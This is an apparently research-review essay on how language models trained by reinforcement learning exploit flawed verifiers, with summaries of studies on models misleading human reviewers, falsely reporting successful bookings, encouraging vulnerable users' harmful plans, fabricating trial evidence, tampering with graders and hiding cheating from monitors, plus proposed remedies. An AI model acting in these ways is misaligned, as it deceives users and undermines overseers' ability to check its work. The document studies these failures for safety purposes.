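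A toy-model experiment compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted one wrong answer on every problem and many others on single problems. Removing the shared error left the generator with an accuracy of 98.7%, while removing an equal number of scattered errors left it with 90.9%. With larger training steps, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. An ordinary audit would have rated the two repairs as equal. Most of the smaller gap also appeared in a control without shared parameters, so only the larger gap can clearly be attributed to learning across prompts. The size of the training step also affected whether errors became more or less common, so the toy model cannot provide a threshold for real systems.

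### Training beside an exact checker

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the damage that flawed verifiers do on a task where a program can calculate the true quality of every output. The generator, a four-billion-parameter model, explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool it uses and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The true quality of an explanation depends on whether it cites those features and no others.

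The researchers trained the generator against deliberately flawed verifiers for 150 steps, while the exact checker scored every output without influencing the training. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half an error. True quality was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

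| Verifier used for training | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks whether the relevant features are present | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with a 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
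| Misreads each feature with a 5% probability | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Cannot distinguish some similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

With the two verifiers that didn't penalise irrelevant features, the generator learned to pad its explanations. The full list of features always determines the decision, so a generator can get full marks by citing all of them. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. Suppose three features matter and an explanation cites eight, including those three. Recall is perfect but precision is 3/8, so the usual combined score (F1) is 0.55. The flawed verifiers would still give this explanation as much credit as a concise one.

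The verifier that checked only the decision caused a different problem, a lack of any learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. The generator nearly always stated the right decision already, so all outputs in a group earned the same reward.

Random misreading did more harm here than we would expect from mathematics, where training tolerates noise. Each explanation involves ten features, so a 15% chance of misreading each one means that about 80% of outputs (1 − 0.85¹⁰) have at least one feature misread. A small error rate on each item of a rubric or checklist may therefore lead to a large error rate for the whole score.

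The researchers also distinguished optimistic verifiers, which score outputs too high on average, from pessimistic ones. After allowing for steps without a learning signal, they estimated that each unit of selection error did 2.3 times as much damage with optimistic verifiers as with pessimistic ones. Their explanation is that optimistic errors reward bad behaviour that the generator can learn, while pessimistic errors mostly waste good outputs.

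A second implementation reproduced the direction of these results but not their size. The verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough lowered quality in all ten further runs, in seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the loss relative to exact rewards was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments. The researchers could not explain the difference. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage, by a factor of 3.2, though the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The audit may help developers rank verifiers, but they cannot use it to predict how much quality will be lost.

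### Why one language-model judge did no harm

The generator trained with the language-model judge in the last row scored 0.865, close to the average of 0.871 for exact rewards. Other judges have caused collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe one generator that came to produce little more than an opening phrase in 94% of its outputs, because its judge accepted such answers. With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed on a mathematics dataset, mostly into empty outputs. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports a run with a process reward model in which the reward reached its maximum within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero.

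These results are compatible because the harmless judge had a much narrower task. The judges that caused collapses assessed whether an answer or a step was right, whereas the harmless judge only identified the features each explanation cited. A program then calculated the reward from the exact rules. An empty answer or a confident claim to be correct could not have earned full marks unless the judge reported features that the generator never mentioned.

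The judge's errors also barely affected the ranking of explanations, since it preferred the worse explanation only 9% of the time. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the generator to exploit the judge, because the judge gave higher scores than the exact checker at the start of training. But GRPO removes any amount added equally to all the outputs in a group, so the ranking mattered, not the overall level of the scores.

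The result still comes from only one run of 150 steps. If half of all runs with a judge collapse, as happened in the case with ten runs, a single run has an even chance of making that judge look safe. Lyu and colleagues provide somewhat stronger evidence that a judge can resist simple exploits. One of their judges, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no generator exploited it in six runs. Training generators against written rubrics adds another problem, because a judge can apply a bad rubric without error.

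A judge can also reward style while the outputs still look reasonable, which is harder to notice than a collapse. *Reward Under Attack* tested for this by rewording a trained generator's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained generator, so about 43% of the apparent improvement depended on wording.

### Drift without training, and attempts at repair

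A generator can come to exploit a judge's errors even if its parameters never change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one language model revised essays and also judged them, giving ratings and comments. Its ratings rose over successive revisions, but human ratings stagnated or fell. Like best-of-K, the revision process searched for text the judge rated highly, and the writer and judge had the same blind spots. The gap between the judge's ratings and human ratings depended on the model's size and how much context the two roles shared.

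One extra check can sometimes repair a verifier. Gaia2, a benchmark that Meta released in 2025, tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps and uses a language-model judge for the parts that exact rules cannot check. During a training run, an agent learned to write needlessly complicated content that the judge wrongly accepted. The developers closed this loophole by adding a check on the content's style. The repair worked because they had looked at the outputs and could describe what was wrong.

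In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the first pattern the generator had exploited. The generator then exploited another pattern, starting only 10 to 20 steps later than before. Developers who repair one error should therefore measure how exposed the remaining errors are before they resume training.

Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the flawed checker with the exact one at regular intervals, a repair that doesn't require anyone to identify the error. Using the exact checker once every ten steps turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every other step. Even then, the generators usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker ended up accepting almost everything, so nearly all the useful feedback came from the steps with the exact one.

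## What changes when the generator can influence its evaluator?

A fixed verifier has a fixed set of errors, and training can only find them. If the generator's outputs can change the reviewer, the scoring process or the standard of judgement, training can also create new errors. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program. It may write a confident explanation that convinces a reviewer to approve a faulty repair (persuasion). It may edit the test file, which changes how its repair is scored (tampering). Or its repairs may become the examples from which later reviewers learn what a good repair looks like, which changes the standard (drift).

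When the verifier is a language model with fixed parameters, persuasion is hard to distinguish from an ordinary error. The model keeps no memory of an output after scoring it, so a misleading argument is just another input that triggers a false positive. But if a generator convinces a human reviewer of a falsehood, the reviewer may remember it and rely on it when judging later outputs.

### Training that made people worse reviewers

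*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested persuasion on real people, using generators trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the generator chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers each had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

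The team designed the training rewards to imitate such reviewers. For the story questions, they used either a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments or one trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | Rise in overall approval |
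|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Reviewers who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained generator's work (558 seconds, against 540), so they hadn't become careless. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of reviewers made more errors on the trained generator's outputs, so the extra errors didn't come from just a few gullible people.

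The trained generator invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the reviewers' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The original generator's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its fault was easier to find.

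Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this effect came from faults in the training set-up. The reward models for the story questions saw the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could not reward correct answers for being correct. The training code also cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the generator cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, the generator can increase its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

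The critics supplied the full stories, switched to a newer generator, let it reason step by step, and repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the generator learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings, although they found that the code had also cut about a third of the programming prompts. Wen's team told the critics it had deliberately limited the reward models' information because human reviewers work under similar limits.

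The human false-positive rates measure only how those outputs affected those reviewers. They are weak evidence about a training run in which the generator can find the correct answer and the reward model can check it. Wen and colleagues also found that a generator trained on true correctness misled people far less often. The incentive to persuade therefore seems to depend on how hard it is to earn the reward by answering correctly.

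### Rewards from users

Users are easier to influence than paid annotators in one respect, because their messages reveal something about them. An annotator is usually anonymous to the generator, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a generator does with information about its users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, repeatedly collecting new conversations and updating the model.

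In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted support for harmful plans, and the assistant learned to encourage those plans. The behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already undergone safety training.

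The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible. Random checks would often miss this, since a reader would have to read 149 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one vulnerable user.

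Two attempts to reduce the harmful behaviour had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety data into training hardly reduced it in the therapy setting, even at 75% of the data, although the model's scores improved on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

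All these users were language models, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Their experiments show what training can do when a minority of users is vulnerable, but they don't measure how large that minority is among real users.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training for immediate user satisfaction affects how closely a generator's claims follow the information it has. A shopping assistant knew that a product had the feature a customer wanted, knew that it lacked the feature, or had no information about the feature. The customer could see only the price.

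| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training had mainly weakened the connection between the assistant's claims and the facts. Its answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggest that it had not become much more confused about the facts themselves. A customer who gives a rating before using the product cannot penalise a false claim about it, so the timing of the feedback is part of the problem.

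A language model can take the user's place as the evaluator. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. The reward was the change in a juror model's stated probability of conviction over three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims a prosecutor invented. With a sceptical juror, the smaller prosecutor's average change in that probability rose from 0.49 to 0.86, while its invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

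Honest methods could also persuade the juror. Across 8,800 transcripts, logical argument was among the strategies associated with larger changes in belief, as were misrepresentation and fabrication. The reward did not distinguish between these strategies. Not every fabrication looked like deliberate deception, since the prosecutors became worse at recognising fabrications as training continued, even when asked about them outside the trial. This experiment rewarded persuasion directly, so it tests what that incentive produces but doesn't show how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

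### The GPT-4o update

The problem appeared in a product in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

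OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the account does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

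Before release, standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong. This disagreement had pointed to the problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to the people whose approval the update had helped to win.

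### Changing the score itself

Reward tampering means influencing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task better. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2021) sets out the problem. A generator might alter the program that computes the score, that program's inputs, or the feedback developers use to build a reward model. Rewriting a test suite is both reward hacking and tampering, while printing the suite's expected results is only reward hacking.

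In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles and let them overwrite the code that checked their solutions. Only two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then had six models start by imitating about 15,600 solutions from another model, fewer than 200 of which (1.2%) contained tampering. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of the six began tampering within 100 training steps, and their ability to solve the puzzles honestly collapsed. The other four tampered little or not at all. Filtering out solutions that failed the real task before the imitation stage prevented the inherited tampering.

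Tampering can also return after it seems to have stopped. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Wu and Tang gave models programming problems and an evaluator that the models could overwrite. Gupta and Joshi report that early attempts to tamper failed and became less frequent. The attempts later returned and succeeded, most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering in 99.9% of its outputs and solved only 1.2% of problems. Developers who watch only the first part of such a run might conclude that training had removed the behaviour.

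Wu and Tang found a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked these shortcuts, and during training they reduced the advantage of outputs that showed it strongly. Tampering fell to 24.9% and the share of solved problems rose to 12.0%. Tampering remained at 72.3% when they suppressed the pattern only while the trained model was writing its answers. Developers may not need to detect intent if they can secure the evaluator. In one test of agents that use software tools, securing the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

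Learning to cheat on tests may affect behaviour elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training system. According to the summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, models that discovered ways to hack the reward went on to misbehave on unrelated tests, including by attempting to sabotage safety research. However, the Anthropic team had first given the models information about the hacks, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would discover them unaided. When the training prompt presented the hacks as acceptable, the models still learned them but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

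OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that they seemed to focus mainly on how their scorer worked. This did not happen in training, but training against a monitor carries a related risk. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that heavily penalising a model's suspicious reasoning could make a monitor less likely to flag that reasoning while the model kept cheating.

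### Outputs that shape later judgements

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" in 2020 for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news recommender that favours outrage may drive away calmer readers. The remaining readers click more often, so the recommender's score rises even though its recommendations are no better for anyone.

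The incentive to cause such a shift can stay hidden. A recommender that learns only from the next click is not rewarded for changing its future audience. But if developers run several recommenders for months and keep the one with the most clicks, they favour recommenders that have changed their audiences in ways that bring more clicks. In the 2020 experiments, adding an outer selection process like this could lead learners to change their audience in simple environments. Moving the learners between environments during training countered this, because a learner then no longer benefited from the audience it had changed. Developers who choose between versions of a chatbot by long-term user ratings create a similar selection process.

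*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) examines the case in which people's preferences change. As an invented example of the difficulty, suppose a reader rates well-sourced answers 0.8 and flattering ones 0.4. After the first flattering answer, the reader's taste changes, and they then rate flattering answers 0.9 and well-sourced ones 0.5.

| Six answers in a row | Total of the ratings given at the time | Total by the original taste | Total by the changed taste |
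|---|---|---|---|
| All well sourced | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| All flattering | 4.9 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

A generator trained on the reader's total ratings over six answers earns slightly more reward by changing the reader's taste than by giving well-sourced answers. With five answers the two strategies earn the same, and with fewer, giving well-sourced answers earns more. The longer the period over which developers add up the reward, the more the generator gains by influencing the person who gives it.

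An evaluator's original preferences are not always the right standard for judging a generator's influence, because people also change their standards by learning. A good teacher would score badly if pupils judged only by their first opinions. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an AI system should aim for when preferences can change, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. The problem is therefore partly about values, and better measurement of current preferences would not solve it.

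Verifiers can also drift if developers train the next reward model on the reader's recent ratings, because the model learns the reader's changed taste and passes it on to later generators. This differs from deliberately retraining a verifier to correct its errors, because nobody has decided that the new standard is better. The argument for drift relies mainly on theory and simple simulations, and neither work measured how much a deployed chatbot changes its users' standards.

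### Why a persuaded panel agrees

Persuasion tends to make reviewers commit the same errors, because an output that persuades one reviewer will often persuade the rest. Suppose three people review every wrong output, their errors are independent, and each has the false-positive rate that Wen and colleagues measured.

| Wrong outputs | All three reject | Reviewers split | All three approve | Majority approves |
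|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions (task-specific), before training | 21% | 73% | 7% | 37% |
| Story questions (task-specific), after training | 4% | 68% | 28% | 72% |
| Programming, before training | 35% | 63% | 3% | 21% |
| Programming, after training | 14% | 75% | 11% | 47% |

On the story questions, the share of split verdicts falls only slightly, while the share of wrong answers that all three reviewers approve quadruples. In programming, split verdicts become more common because some unanimous rejections become split. A developer who monitored only the rate of split verdicts would see little change on the story questions, and in programming might suspect that the programs had become harder. The assumption that the reviewers judge independently is also optimistic, because they will tend to approve the same convincing outputs.

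A generator can fool even a stronger judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which generators trained against reasoning models also fooled the separate judge meant to measure true quality. The generators won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

Tampering can defeat even reviewers who cannot be persuaded. If three verifiers work differently but all rely on the same test report, an agent that alters the report can mislead all three. If reviewers' standards drift in the same direction, they will agree about new outputs, and only a comparison with older verdicts would show the change.

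A reviewer who approaches the output differently can restore disagreement between verifiers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a generator had learned to claim that its science answers met the grading rubric, often without supplying the required content. It made such claims in 75.2% of its responses. When the researchers told the same judge not to give credit for these claims alone, the generator's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second generator, which had first learned from a teacher model's feedback on its own outputs, rarely made such claims, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

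Wei and colleagues relied on a similar change of role. They used the same model as the juror and as the judge that counted invented claims, but they instructed the judge to look for fabrications. Researchers may therefore learn more about persuasion by giving one model two sets of instructions than by giving several models the same ones. But in both studies, the researchers already knew what to look for.

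### Removing the incentive

Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020 as a remedy for tampering. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action and receives feedback on that action, so an action that corrupts the feedback can raise its own reward. In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, drawn independently from its current policy. Training uses only the feedback on the second action.

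Suppose honest work deserves a score of 0.6 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering changes any score that arrives in the same step to 1. Ordinary training reinforces tampering, because it earns 1 instead of 0.6. Now suppose the agent is trained with decoupled approval and tampers in 10% of steps. When it asks about honest work, the average score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. When it asks about tampering, the average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. If t is the share of steps with tampering, honest work leads by 0.6(1 − t), so tampering weakens the training signal but cannot reverse it.

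Uesato and colleagues proved that their method gives agents the right incentives under a broad class of feedback corruption, and it also worked in simulated three-dimensional environments where agents could tamper. The guarantee depends on the kind of tampering, however. If the agent could corrupt the feedback so that tampering was approved and honest work rejected, tampering would score higher on average once it occurred in more than 37.5% of steps. The method also offers little protection against persuasion, because a reviewer has to read the persuasive text in order to review it.

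MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2025, targets multi-step plans. Each step receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The rewards that later steps receive do not affect the training of earlier ones.

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. Its program passes trivial tests 95% of the time and thorough tests 60% of the time, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. With MONA, an overseer rates the tests when the agent writes them, perhaps 0.8 for thorough ones and 0.2 for trivial ones, and the program's later success doesn't change that rating. The overseer only has to judge whether the first step looks sensible, not discover the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary training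 produced, both in two-step tasks with language models and in a simple grid world with longer plans. However, the agent will also miss good plans whose early steps the overseer undervalues.

MONA would also remove the incentive in the example with six answers, where flattery is rewarded only through later ratings. However, it cannot stop a single output from persuading its reviewer. The therapy and political conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiments consisted of one reply each, so there was no later reward for MONA to remove, and the harmful behaviour still emerged.

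Remedies for persuasion itself are less developed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling each training example by how easily the evaluator is swayed, then deploying the generator with a label for a stricter evaluator than any used in training. The generator would have to extrapolate correctly to this stricter oversight. In the prosecutor experiments, Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by describing acceptable strategies, adding a few honest demonstrations and penalising the dishonest strategies that a judge detected. Training the prosecutors to recognise fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The penalties relied on a complete list of evidence for every case, which reviewers of open-ended work seldom have.

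## Does it help to retrain the verifiers alongside the generator?

A developer who finds a generator exploiting a verifier can retrain the verifier on the generator's latest outputs and then continue training the generator. Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that developers of coding agents will have to do this continually, because no fixed reward stays effective as a generator improves.

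Users often can't say what they want until they see a program that lacks it, so the team expects every verifier to have gaps. A new verifier gives useful guidance at first. Later, either the generator finds the verifier's errors, or almost every output passes and the scores no longer separate good work from better work. Updating the verifier restores the guidance until the same thing happens again. The team also thinks that every common type of verifier falls short on scale, coverage or resistance to exploitation. Tests can be run at the scale of training and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only part of what the user wants. Model judges also scale and cover more, but a strong generator can exploit them. Human experts cover what the user wants and are hard to fool, but they cost too much to use at the scale of training.

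### Four rewards for coding agents

The Qwen team built a different reward for each of four kinds of task.

| Task | Source of the reward | Main result | Updated during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in existing software | Tests, plus a monitor of the agent's actions | Fixes without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% | Only the monitor |
| Building web pages | A model judge that sees the page in use | Score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 | No |
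| Everyday coding requests | Users' reactions in their next messages | 59.8% of test bugs fixed, against 54.2% for plain fine-tuning | No |
| Writing whole programs | An agent that inspects and tests the code | Score of 23.5 with selected training data, against 21.6 with random data | No |

The monitor was added because some agents passed the tests by taking shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. Agents retrieved a solution in only 4.3% of runs, but those runs passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. The monitor penalises actions that match a list of suspicious patterns. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads recent runs, especially those that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any new recurring shortcuts to the list.

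Across three sets of bugs, the share of runs that passed the tests with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The total pass rate also fell, from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the unmonitored agent. However, the monitor's list of shortcuts also determined which fixes counted as clean, so any shortcut missing from it would have been counted as clean too. The experiment didn't compare the updated list with a fixed one, so it supports monitoring an agent's actions more than updating the monitor.

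The web-page judge improved on a fixed verifier. Judges given only code and screenshots scored longer code higher, and generators learned to write increasingly long code. The new judge is given recordings of a browser clicking through the page, and output length stayed stable when generators trained on its scores.

To train on everyday requests, the Qwen team had a language model label 535,737 exchanges between engineers and a coding assistant by how the engineer reacted. Only 3.5% of the reactions were positive and 20.0% were negative. Training then made approved work more likely and rejected work less likely. The team chose not to train a reward model on the reactions because they expected a stronger generator to exploit it. The data came from past conversations, and the team plans to learn from new reactions as they arrive but has not yet done so.

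The agent that judged whole programs needed careful instructions, because with early versions it sometimes repaired the generator's code before marking it. More detailed rules raised the rate at which it picked the best of up to four programs from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even longer rules lowered it to 59.6%. Its choices improved training on 9,139 examples, though training for longer on all 19,050 examples did slightly better (24.8). *The Verification Horizon* makes a plausible case for updating verifiers alongside the generator, but its experiments hardly test the idea, and it leaves joint training of this evaluator and the generator to future work.

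### Collecting fresh labels

The simplest way to move a verifier is iterated RLHF. People compare outputs from the current generator, developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and the generator trains against the new model. Then the cycle repeats. People's choices are the anchor, the outside signal that keeps the process tied to quality. (Afrin and Shihab used the same word for a separate estimate of quality.)

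Suppose people like summaries of about 100 words, but the first comparisons cover only summaries of 40 to 80 words. The reward model learns that longer is better, and the generator starts writing 200-word summaries. In the next round, people compare summaries of 150 and 200 words and prefer the shorter ones, so the retrained reward model learns that summaries can be too long. Without retraining, it would have kept favouring longer summaries.

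Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied repeated rounds of retraining the verifier and generator in 2025, using simulated preferences. Both overoptimisation and the gains tended to shrink from one round to the next. Restarting the generator from its original version in each round was safest, but it limited how much the generator could improve. Generators that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had overoptimised early, so a better verifier doesn't automatically undo the damage done by a worse one. One likely reason is that a generator that writes only one kind of answer gives people little to compare.

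Fresh labels also correct only the errors that people notice. If people overrate confident citations, as the three verifiers did with Answer 4, each new round of labels will contain the same error.

### Paying a critic to find real faults

People can't check every claim in every output, so *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second language model, the critic, to choose which ones to check. In the main experiment, a generator writes a short biography and the critic names one claim that it thinks is false. An external validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false and appears in the biography, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0, so the critic can't win by inventing faults.

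A hypothetical example shows what the critic adds. A biography makes 20 claims, two of them false. If the validator checks one claim at random, this biography passes 90% of the time. A flawless biography always passes, so the difference in average reward is only 0.1. If a critic instead chooses the one claim to check, and picks a false one 60% of the time, the flawed biography passes 40% of the time and the difference grows to 0.6.

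When an eight-billion-parameter generator wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training with a fixed reward model that scored whole biographies reached 72.3%. The gain was smaller on programming tasks, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. With the stronger of two starting models, the average rose from 55.1% to 56.6%.

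A critic can also be too good, because the contest is informative only while each side sometimes wins. The untrained generator made about 12 false claims per biography, so an infallible critic would have won almost every time. Nearly every output would then have scored zero, leaving the generator with no better outputs to learn from.

A critic of this kind could help with errors that a panel shares, such as the one on Answer 4. It might dispute an output the panel agreed on by pointing to a citation that doesn't support the claim it's cited for, and a validator could then check that one citation. But the critic would learn to look for bad citations only if the validator could recognise them.

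### Provers, debaters and discriminators

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a different contest, called a prover-verifier game, to make solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check. A small verifier learned from an answer key to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that it accepted. In each round, the verifier retrained on both provers' work, and it became harder to fool. People with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's, so the training had also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people.

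In debate, two models defend different answers, a judge picks a winner, and the winner earns the reward, so training needs no answer key. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one. The judge can stay fixed because the opponent adapts. To reward correct answers, debate relies on the judge's ability to recognise a sound rebuttal and on any evidence the judge can check.

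In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on questions about long stories that the judge could not read in full. The judge, a language model, became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement, so the gain depended on having an opponent. However, if a judge favours confident language, both debaters will learn to use it, and training gives neither an incentive to point it out.

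Human examples can be an anchor too. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a discriminator to tell human-written outputs from the generator's. If an output passes an automatic check, the generator's reward is the probability the discriminator assigns to the output being human-written. Otherwise, the reward is zero.

This design shows clearly why a verifier may have to move. Suppose that 90% of human bug fixes are small edits and 10% are complete rewrites, while the generator makes small edits only 20% of the time. For any type of fix, the best possible discriminator gives a probability of

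human share / (human share + generator's share)

Suppose humans make small edits 90% of the time and rewrites 10% of the time, while the generator makes small edits 20% of the time and rewrites 80% of the time. A discriminator that estimates the probability that a change is human, given equal numbers of human and generated changes, scores a small edit 0.9/1.1 = 0.82 and a rewrite 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so training favours small edits. Once the generator matches the human shares, a retrained discriminator scores both at 0.5, and training no longer favours either. A frozen discriminator would still give scores of 0.82 and 0.11, and would push the generator to make small edits even when a rewrite was needed.

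In the bug-fixing experiment, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the fixes stayed about as small as human ones. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the generator learned to rewrite programs from scratch. The method also helped on number puzzles with a checker that could be fooled. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with little reward hacking, while training on the flawed checker alone ended in hacking. The discriminator can discourage a hack only if that hack is rare in the human examples, and it will also discourage good solutions that no person would have written.

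### How joint training can collapse

When the same model writes answers and judges them, it may learn to earn reward without getting better at either. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, describe two ways this can happen and rules to prevent them. Their model writes four solutions to a programming problem, then compares them in pairs and gives each solution a score v, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Tests show whether each solution is correct (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). The model earns reward as a writer for passing the tests, and as a judge for scores close to y.

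In the first collapse, the judge gives every solution a middling score. If the reward for a score were simply 1 − |v − y|, a score of 0.5 would always receive 0.5. A judge that can't tell whether a solution is correct would do no better by guessing 0 or 1, since half of its guesses would receive nothing. Singh and colleagues therefore give no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of y. A middling score then receives nothing, while guessing 0 or 1 still receives 0.5 on average.

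The second collapse starts with the writer. Empty programs are obviously wrong, so a judge that compares two of them can score both at 0 and earn full reward. Because the same parameters serve both roles, training could drift towards empty answers that are easy to judge. To prevent this, the judge trains only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution, so the model can't earn reward for judging two empty programs.

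The rule limits the judge's training on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, four attempts include a correct one only 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). The other 66% of the time, the judge gets no training. It also never trains on pairs of plausible but wrong solutions, which it will often meet when choosing among answers to a hard problem.

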